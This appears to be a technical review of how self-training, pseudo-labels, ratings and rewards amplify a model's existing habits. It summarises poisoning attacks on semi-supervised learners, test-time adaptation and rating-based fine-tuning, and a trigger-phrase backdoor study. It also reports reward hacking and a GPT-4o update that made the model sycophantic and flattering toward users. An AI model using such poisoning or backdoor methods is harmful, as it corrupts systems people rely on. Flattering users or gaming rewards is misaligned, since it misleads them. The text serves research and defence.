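Deleting a mistaken lesson from an agent's memory may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how such a lesson influences the agent's next task, and the agent then writes a new lesson based on that task. Anyone correcting the agent has to find these later lessons as well. The difficulty lies in the stored text, and the weights have not become harder to change, so this is not entrenchment. Clearing the whole memory would return the model to its original probabilities, unless the system also updates its weights as it runs.

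## Training a model on its own guesses

When a model trains on its own answers, training changes its weights, so the effect persists even without the text that produced it. The risk is that the model may treat a wrong answer as a correct label and so reinforce its own error.

### How an error becomes its own evidence

Basic pseudo-labelling has four steps:

1. Train the network on the few examples that have real labels.
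2. Have it guess labels for the unlabelled examples.
3. Keep the most confident guesses and treat them as correct.
4. Train on the real labels and these guesses together, then go back to step 2.

Suppose the A/B model gives A a probability of 0.9 on a group of similar photographs that really show B. The pseudo-label A produces a push of 0.1 towards A. This makes the model more confident on the next pass without any new information, so the wrong label is more likely to pass any threshold. Only real labels on similar photographs push the other way. If the network treats all these photographs alike, and a share f of its training examples has the real label B, the average push on A is (1 − f)(1 − p) − fp, or 1 − f − p, where p is the probability the model gives A. That probability settles at 1 − f, where the average push is zero. With one real label in every hundred examples, the model ends up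 giving the wrong label a probability of 0.99.

A soft pseudo-label records all the model's probabilities instead of just its top answer. In principle, this keeps the model from reinforcing its own guesses, because a target of 0.9 doesn't change a model that already assigns 0.9, and even a few real labels can eventually correct its errors. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels, which they had found to work better, and updated them after each pass through the data. They also added a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, because soft labels give weak guidance.

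That penalty brings some of the problem back. With two answers, it pushes the leading one up by p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. At p = 0.9 the push is about 0.20, or 0.08 at the weight Arazo and colleagues used. If the leading answer is wrong, one real label per hundred examples pushes it back down by only 0.009, so the mistake grows. Sixteen real labels per hundred push it down by 0.14, which is enough to shrink the mistake.

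Their experiments also depended heavily on the supply of real labels. When only 500 of the CIFAR-10 training photographs kept their labels, a batch of 100 contained about one. Arazo and colleagues tried setting a minimum of 16 labelled photographs per batch. They also tried mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions and makes a network less overconfident. The error rates on photographs held back from training were:

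| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

A network trained on only the 500 labelled photographs had an error rate of about 44% on the separate test set. Plain pseudo-labelling was therefore probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled photographs, although the comparison isn't exact because the network trained only on labelled photographs had extra safeguards against overfitting. More real labels per batch did not always help, as a minimum of 64 raised the error with mixup to 19.40%. The remedies were also less effective on a different network design, which still had an error of 29.50% with both remedies and needed further safeguards to reach 10.94%.

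Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong answers rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling. This comes closer to measuring amplification than the error rates do. But the set of wrongly classified photographs changes from one pass to the next, so some of the rise could come from the network correcting its less certain mistakes.

The damage seems to happen early. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network to separate two crescents of points with FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 real labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes. Temporarily adding better pseudo-labels from a clustering program helped most at the very start of training.

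This could mean that early errors become entrenched, or just that there are more errors to fix at the start. The only way to tell which would be to train the model on correct labels afterward.

### When the favoured answer is usually better

Self-training can work well when a model's confident answers are also its better ones. Huang, Block and colleagues developed a theory of this case, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). Training a model on its own output cannot add outside information, but it can make what the model already contains easier to retrieve.

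A language model can easily calculate the probability of a complete response by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but finding the most probable response is much harder. Suppose a model starts with the word X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. After X there are ten equally likely endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 6%. After Y one ending has a 90% chance, so that response has a probability of 36%. A program that takes the most likely word at each step starts with X and misses the most probable response.

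One method Huang and colleagues analyse draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model, and fine-tunes the model on it. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the original model's most probable response.

Training a model on its own guesses requires the best response to turn up among the draws. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty of this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the best response's probability. Even the response a model ranks highest can be rare. If its probability is 0.01 for every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and a set of 50 draws contains it only about 39% of the time. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of draws needed by any method that only draws responses and calculates their probabilities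 grows in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement for some kinds of model.

The theory gives the conditions under which training will reach the model's most probable response, but experiments are needed to determine whether that response is correct. In every combination of model and task that Huang and colleagues examined, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses was always more accurate than choosing one at random, and often more accurate than choosing the most likely word at each step.

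They then fine-tuned two models on the responses chosen this way. Compared with the original model choosing the most likely word at each step, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19.2% on competition mathematics, 12.5% on logic puzzles and 1.8% on school arithmetic. Mistral-7B improved by 8.9% on competition mathematics, with a large margin of error. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked combinations that looked promising before training and reported the best version saved during each run.

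Sharpening failed when the original model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. It also failed when it favoured short answers. A 100-word solution with a probability of 0.9 per word has an overall probability of about 0.00003, while a 20-word answer at 0.8 per word has about 0.012. Selecting by probability can therefore discard the reasoning that would have produced the right answer.

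### Steering a learner without any labels

An outsider can exploit pseudo-labelling to teach a model a chosen error. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, considered a company that collects unlabelled pictures from the internet. The attacker can put pictures online but cannot label them.

To make the network classify a particular photograph of a dog as a bird, an attacker finds a bird photograph in the labelled data and blends it with the dog, pixel by pixel, to make a series of pictures that runs from all bird to all dog. The attacker then adds these pictures to the unlabelled data. The network learns the bird photograph from its real label and gives the same label to the first blend, which is almost identical. Once the network is confident enough in that guess, the guess becomes a training label and makes the network more confident that the next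 blend is a bird. This repeats along the series until the network classifies the dog as a bird. In one run with FixMatch, the network recognised the bird end of the series after about ten passes through the data and misclassified the dog end after about 80.

At each step, the network learns from a picture that agrees with its latest guess. A series of confirming inputs can therefore lead a model to an answer it would not otherwise have given. This works only if the blends are close enough together. When Carlini placed too few near the target, the label spread about 90% of the way and stopped. The most successful spacing put three times as many blends near the bird end as near the dog end.

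With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, adding about 50 blended pictures, or 0.1% of the unlabelled data, produced the chosen error in seven of eight attempts. Across three training methods and three sets of images, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. In a larger test of 1,600 shortened training runs, it succeeded in 51%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

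More accurate training methods were easier to mislead. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against four older ones, whose accuracy was around 60%. Carlini suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including anything an attacker has added. FixMatch is accurate because it spreads a few real labels to similar pictures, and the attack relies on the same process.

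To check this, Carlini trained the newer methods for less time on a smaller network. Their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, and the attack succeeded less often. But shorter training also gives a label less time to spread, so this does not prove that accuracy itself causes the weakness. Extra real labels made models more accurate and often harder to attack. When the number of labels on CIFAR-10 rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success rate fell from five in eight to one in eight against a method called MixMatch, but stayed at seven in eight against FixMatch.

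Carlini also tried the attack without knowing any of the labelled pictures. The attack then needed 1% of the unlabelled data to succeed about half the time. Every attempt changed the target's label, but often to a class the attacker had not chosen. This happened when the network became confident about a picture in the middle of the series before the others, and its guess for that picture spread to both ends.

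The attack was easier when the company started from an existing network whose weights the attacker knew. The attacker could then search for a picture very close to the target that the network already assigned to the desired class, which shortened the path. So knowing what a model already holds helps an outsider choose where to begin.

### Models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps adjusting itself after deployment, for instance to cope with fog or a noisy camera. A simple method, TENT, changes some of the network's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions on each new batch of images. This makes the network more confident without checking whether its predictions are correct. Because a batch may contain images from several users, one user's images can affect the predictions for another's.

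In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied a powerful attacker who could see the network's current weights and everyone else's images. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs, an attacker who controlled 10 images in a batch of 200 could force a chosen label on another user's image more than 92% of the time. On a degraded version of CIFAR-10, an attacker with the same number of images succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time.

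Most of this effect came from the way many classifiers rescale their internal activity, not from learning from guesses. They use the average and spread of the current batch, which the malicious images distorted. A method that only recalculated the average and spread, without training on any predictions, was the most vulnerable in nearly every test.

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a more realistic attacker, who knows the network's original weights but not its current ones, cannot see other users' images, and must submit malicious images while the system is running. Within these limits, a version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average error of seven adaptation methods on degraded CIFAR-10 images from 18.28% to 20.05%.

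Two new attacks raised the average error to about 36%. To design them, Su and colleagues trained a stand-in network to imitate the answers the attacker received. They also kept the internal activity produced by malicious images close to that of normal ones, so that the damage would carry over to other users. The average was still below the 43.81% error of a network that did not adapt.

That average hides large differences between methods. TENT's error rose from 19.72% to 73.86% when the attacker sent images that made the network uncertain among several wrong classes. CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time, kept their error below 21% under every attack. EATA ignores uncertain images. Its error rose from 18.03% to 29.73% when the attacker sent such images, and to 45.20% with images crafted to make the network confidently wrong. A confidence filter thus protects against uncertain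 inputs but leaves the system open to inputs that agree with the network's current mistake.

### Rewards from a majority vote

Language models can adapt in a similar way through test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. This is a form of sharpening, because the vote favors the final answer the model is already most likely to give. Huang and colleagues had found that choosing answers by vote, without training on them, usually helped more than choosing the single most probable response.

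*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the vote. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. More votes solve only the first problem. With two possible answers and a 40% chance of drawing the right one each time, a vote of five picks the right answer 32% of the time, and a vote of 65 only about 5%. A strong majority therefore shows only that another vote would probably give the same answer.

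Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions, mostly mathematics. Ordinary majority-vote training raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in 4, and collapsed in 3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved on all six sets, but the 1.5-billion-weight version fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on one of them. When they examined one model more closely, they found that most of the gain came from problems the original model could already solve by voting. On some other problems, repeated training on a wrong majority made the model worse.

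### Whether the dominant behaviour grows

If majority votes strengthen whatever a model usually does, they should make a cautious model more cautious and a harmful one more harmful. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five models, with between half a billion and eight billion weights, by majority vote on competition mathematics mixed with harmful requests, using six requests for every ten problems. They then tested the models on other requests from the same collection and had a separate model judge the answers.

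The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer before and after training, for three collections of requests:

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

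In 12 of the 15 cases, the model started with mostly safe answers. Harmful answers became rarer in 11 of these and stayed at 1% in the other, as Khattar and colleagues would predict. The main test of their claim is the three cases that began with mostly harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 82% to 94% in one, barely changed in another, from 90% to 88%, and fell from 74% to zero in the third. The table fits about as well with a simpler rule that this training usually makes models refuse more, regardless of how they answered before.

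The single rise is also uncertain. In a separate experiment the same model started at 76% on the same collection, while Llama 1B started at 0% in one experiment and 18% in the other. Differences this large make a 12-point rise hard to interpret.

Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the program counts votes. It takes the last token of each response as its answer, which suits mathematics but not conversation. Refusals tend to end with the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 responses are harmful and 17 are refusals, refusal wins the vote with only 27% of the responses, provided all the refusals end alike and no other ending occurs more than 16 times. The training would then amplify the most common ending, even when most responses do the opposite of what it implies.

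This could explain the fall from 74% to zero, although the researchers did not count the endings in that case. In a preliminary variant, every response without a number received the same blank label, so the vote could not distinguish a refusal from a harmful response without numbers. Refusals still increased, in some runs by more than before, which complicates the explanation. Harmful responses may contain numbers more often than refusals do, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

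Training on mathematics alone helps to show what the harmful requests contributed. It changed the rate of harmful answers by no more than six percentage points in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%. The rate fell less when harmful requests were mixed in, so the improvement in that case can't be attributed to those requests.

When the researchers mixed in harmless instructions instead, harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k became more common in all five models, rising from 4% to 20% in Llama 3B. All five had initially refused most of these requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following ordinary instructions made them more likely to comply in general. If so, training a model on its votes for one kind of request can weaken a pattern it holds about another.

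Mixing in harmful requests also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. Majority-vote training on mathematics alone raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy from 24.0% to 37.7%, but with harmful requests mixed in, the model reached only 32.3% to 36.0%. Across the 15 cases, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on mathematics alone, even though the researchers had lengthened the training so that the models saw as much mathematics as before. In eight cases the model finished less accurate than it started. Llama 8B, which had reached 14.0% after training on mathematics alone, scored zero when the Llama Artifacts requests were added.

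One possible reason, based on the training records, is that the models began to reuse stock phrases on unrelated problems, and Llama 1B often gave 0 as the answer. In the smallest model, withholding the reward whenever the winning label was not a number prevented both the extra refusals and the loss in mathematics. The same filter failed against requests designed to get around it.

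## Rewards and user approval for things the model already says

When a model is trained with rewards or approval, it writes the answers and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a program that checks a final number, a paid rater, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. A score can strengthen what the model already says, but it contains no words, so it can't directly supply a new answer. Scorers can still do more than strengthen existing answers, because they often write the prompt too, and partial credit can lead a model step by step to an answer it almost never gave.

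### How selection changes a model

A plain reward for A raises its score by p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability the model gives A, so the reward has the most effect when the model gives A about half the time. Training programs often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually based on the KL divergence. If training continues until the reward and the penalty balance, the starting odds of A are multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the reward and the strictness of the penalty, but not on p. With a factor of 7.4, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.985, 0.1 becomes 0.45, 0.001 becomes 0.007, and zero stays at zero.

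Preference training uses people's comparisons or ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and widens the score gap between the one the rater preferred and the other. Its loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is how far that gap has widened since training began, β is a number the engineer picks, and σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. At the start Δ is zero, so in the A/B model a pair in which A beats B pushes A's score up by β/2 whatever p is, whereas the push from a confirming label shrinks as p nears 1. But the pair has to contain both answers, and two draws from the model differ with a probability of only 2p(1 − p), or 18% at p = 0.9. The expected push is therefore βp(1 − p), which has the same form as the push from a reward.

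### One user's ratings

A user who wants to promote an answer the model rarely gives can therefore gain a lot from a prompt that makes the answer common. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack. The attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompts and the ratings but not the text of the answers. The prompts make the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one, and the attacker approves only the false one. In trials, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B, an older open model, 68%.

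The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. They wrote 200 to imitate the attacker's and took the other 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used KTO, a training method based on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. One false claim was about an animal that doesn't exist. When asked to choose between that claim and a statement that the animal is not real, the model picked the claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question the researchers would later ask. The test questions included none of the attacker's instructions, and the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

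False financial news spread more easily. The model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time, and training raised that rate to 80.7%. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data, since 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings still produced a rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings on unrelated topics do little to offset consistent ratings on one topic.

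They also promoted an insecure programming shortcut, which turns off a program's check that it has reached the real website. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks.

Invented facts mostly did not appear in open answers. With 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, 10% to 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about both the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves instead of eliciting them from the model, 200 examples were enough to put the false claims in 93% of open answers, so the training method was not the obstacle.

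Hillel and colleagues infer that it is easier to shift a model towards another habit it already has than to install a new concept that contradicts what it knows. The arithmetic of odds gives one reason to expect this. Moving a choice from 5% to 65% multiplies its odds by about 35. If the model had used the insecure shortcut in 4% of its programs, the same factor would bring it to about 60%. A claim the model volunteers once in 100,000 answers would rise only to about one in 3,000, and an experimenter would probably never see it. A multiple-choice question hides this difference because it offers the claim as an option, so the model doesn't have to volunteer it.

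But the experiments don't isolate this cause. The insecure shortcut is one short setting in a line of code, while a false claim takes a whole statement. In the multiple-choice questions, the false news also did better than the insecure code. A cleaner test would measure how often the model gave each answer beforehand and compare answers of similar length.

The attack was much weaker with DPO on the same data. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% for open ones. They describe this as comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. Commercial services may also filter ratings in ways the researchers could not test.

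The attacker in these experiments did more than reinforce what the model already held. The ratings only selected among answers, but the attacker's prompts supplied the wording of the false claim, which the model originally rejected 95% of the time. The results show that approval can change a model's answers, but not how hard the change would be to undo, because the researchers did not follow the attack with corrective training.

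### Rewards assigned at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even random rewards, which, unlike an attacker's ratings, favor no particular output, could make a model much better at mathematics. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The paper's first version also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched wrong labels and 13.8 from rewarding the right format. Random and wrong rewards often didn't improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

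This is puzzling because a reward that ignores the answer doesn't, on average, push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues propose that training amplified a useful tendency. Qwen2.5-Math often writes solutions in the style of computer code, although it can't run the code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%, and for this model they were correct more often than its other solutions.

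The researchers trace the amplification to clipping, a limit in GRPO. Clipping stops training from raising a word's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, commonly 20%, since the model wrote the answer. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, but a word at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Likely words therefore have more room to rise, and random updates no longer cancel out exactly.

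In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training the same model repeatedly with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the words, and the researchers calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as its effect. That calculation alone doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains, because small effects in a consistent direction can add up to more than larger updates that cancel out. The runs without clipping are better evidence, since clipping can't have caused the gains in those runs. The model's answers became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it, but accuracy could rise in either case.

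Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, although that run later broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

Their formula, however, explains only why random labelling would harm a strong model less. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct. In their units, an accurate reward favours the correct answers by a total of 4, and random labelling removes 4 on average. With 12 correct answers, both amounts are 3. The average signal left is zero in each case, so something else has to account for an improvement.

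### Test questions the model had seen

A third explanation is that Qwen's original training data contained the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.

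Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only rewards for correct answers produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

They also found that part of the MATH-500 gain was an artefact of the test's format. The original Qwen model did much worse when a standard chat template surrounded each question. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

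Memorisation does not explain why a model that already contained the answers needed training to give them. To look for a change inside the network, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal activity from a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. Copying it in the layers up to the twentieth reproduced much of the gain in accuracy, but the same procedure had almost no effect in Llama. As training went on, the answers to MATH-500 became easier for the Qwen model to predict, while the complete text of questions and answers became harder. For Llama and OLMo, both became harder to predict.

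Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's accuracy by scaling the activity of particular units. This is good evidence that those units affect accuracy, but weaker evidence that they store memorised answers. The researchers treated any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which could include questions the model had only learned to answer in a better format.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

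Two studies from 2026 used random rewards and varied the prompts and the starting model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems or a broad set of 10,000 chat prompts. The narrow set raised accuracy, while the broad set hardly changed it on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. For OLMo 3, broad prompts eventually ruined general abilities, while narrow prompts mainly damaged mathematics, reducing its score on school arithmetic from 86% to about 32%.

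Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on narrow prompts concentrate a model on answers it was already likely to give, which helps if those answers are right. Qwen's results fit this account, but OLMo's fit it poorly, because a model that starts at 86% accuracy should usually improve when it concentrates on its most likely answers. The two sets of prompts also differed in size, so training repeated each narrow prompt far more often.

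Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the starting model. They used two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen text. They collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards once, and trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards. Each combination had 16 runs, tested on synthetic arithmetic:

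| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the rewarded answers can't be the whole explanation. Memorised test questions can't be either, because the problems were synthetic.

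In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run passed 23%. The prompts contained no problems, so the model could not have been learning to solve any particular one. Training must have changed how it responded to the instruction, perhaps by making it more likely to write out its steps or to put the answer where the grader would find it.

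The best runs are much more striking than the averages. If random rewards change a model in a random direction, a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain 86.5, so random changes alone could produce an average gain. A researcher who picks the best of 16 runs by checking its answers also supplies the information that the rewards lacked. On this reading, Mao and colleagues' results agree better with those of Wu and colleagues, who saw instability and no reliable gain.

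The explanations can all be partly true, because the gain depends on what the model can already do, how the test presents the questions, and chance. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the question open and note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Whatever the explanation, an outsider can't use random rewards to choose which of the model's habits grows stronger.

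### Whether rewards only amplify

These results bear on a wider debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. Clay and colleagues trace the sceptical view to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after training over several attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up as the number grew. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Training that raises its success rate to one in two is very useful, but hardly changes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

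Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7%. A model that never produced the quotation didn't learn it, because it was never rewarded.

All of those rewards were sparse, meaning that the model got credit only for a complete success. A dense reward also gives credit for getting closer. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a single competition problem and used another language model to award partial credit for five steps of the solution. They also prepared two altered versions of the model, one trained beforehand towards the correct answer and one trained away from it. The table gives the share of correct answers:

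| Starting model | Before rewards | After sparse rewards | After dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit works because each step can be common even when the complete solution is rare. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. Only one answer in 100,000 will have all five, but one in ten will have the first. Rewarding the first step makes it routine, then the second appears often enough to reward, and so on. Clay and colleagues report that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one the researchers had used to prepare the altered model.

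They conclude that the supposed limit on reinforcement learning comes from sparse rewards, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that dense rewards can make a rare behaviour dominant. The unaltered model already solved the problem in about 4% of attempts. The version that started at zero earned steadily more partial credit but never gave the right answer. The starting probability alone doesn't determine whether a model needs partial credit. The model that produced the quotation 3.5% of the time needed none, while the one that solved the mathematics problem 3.9% of the time stalled without it.

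A dense reward also contains much more outside information than a thumbs-up, because whoever designs it must know which steps lead to the goal. Giving such a reward is closer to teaching the model than to approving what it already says. An outsider with that much control over the rewards could, in principle, lead a model well away from its usual answers.

### Rewards that favour an existing habit

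Faulty rewards can unintentionally amplify a model's habits. In arithmetic experiments by Gupta and Joshi, a checker wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model learned to rely on it and its real accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage was greater when the model already showed the feature more often and when the feature earned more extra reward. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

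Rewards can also confirm a model's mistakes. In another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers replaced some of the reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Compared with training on correct references, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A method for correcting errors in rewards failed here even when the researchers gave it the true error rate. It assumes that an error is equally likely on any question, but these errors depended on the model's own mistakes.

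The best-known real-world case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

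OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

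If many people are slightly more likely to approve an answer that agrees with them, their ratings together consistently push the model toward agreement, even if no single user does anything unusual. No attacker was involved, and the model probably had this tendency already, since OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. This user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well in it.

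The case is only moderate evidence that user approval amplified a pattern the model already had. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as updates to how the model used memory and recent information. The correction also provides little evidence about how entrenched the habit was. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version of the model, so it never had to train the habit out of the updated one.

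OpenAI traced a later case more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward OpenAI had designed for that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

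OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style, so rewarding a habit in one setting had strengthened it in others. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and when that model also kept mentioning goblins, the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

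## Poisoned training data that agrees or disagrees with the model

An attacker who poisons ratings or unlabelled pictures has to rely on the model's own answers, while one who adds ordinary training text can write the answers too. Researchers have mostly used such text to install new behaviour and have rarely asked whether poisoned text works better when it agrees with what the model already holds.

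Poisoned data should gain only a modest advantage from agreeing with the model, because outside labels push hardest on unlikely answers. In the A/B model, with the same step size as before, raising an answer's probability to 0.5 takes about 28 labels from 0.01 and about 63 from 0.00001. An answer that starts out a thousand times less likely needs only a little more than twice as many labels.

### Poison that contradicts the model

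In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

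The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 in models of every size. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice.

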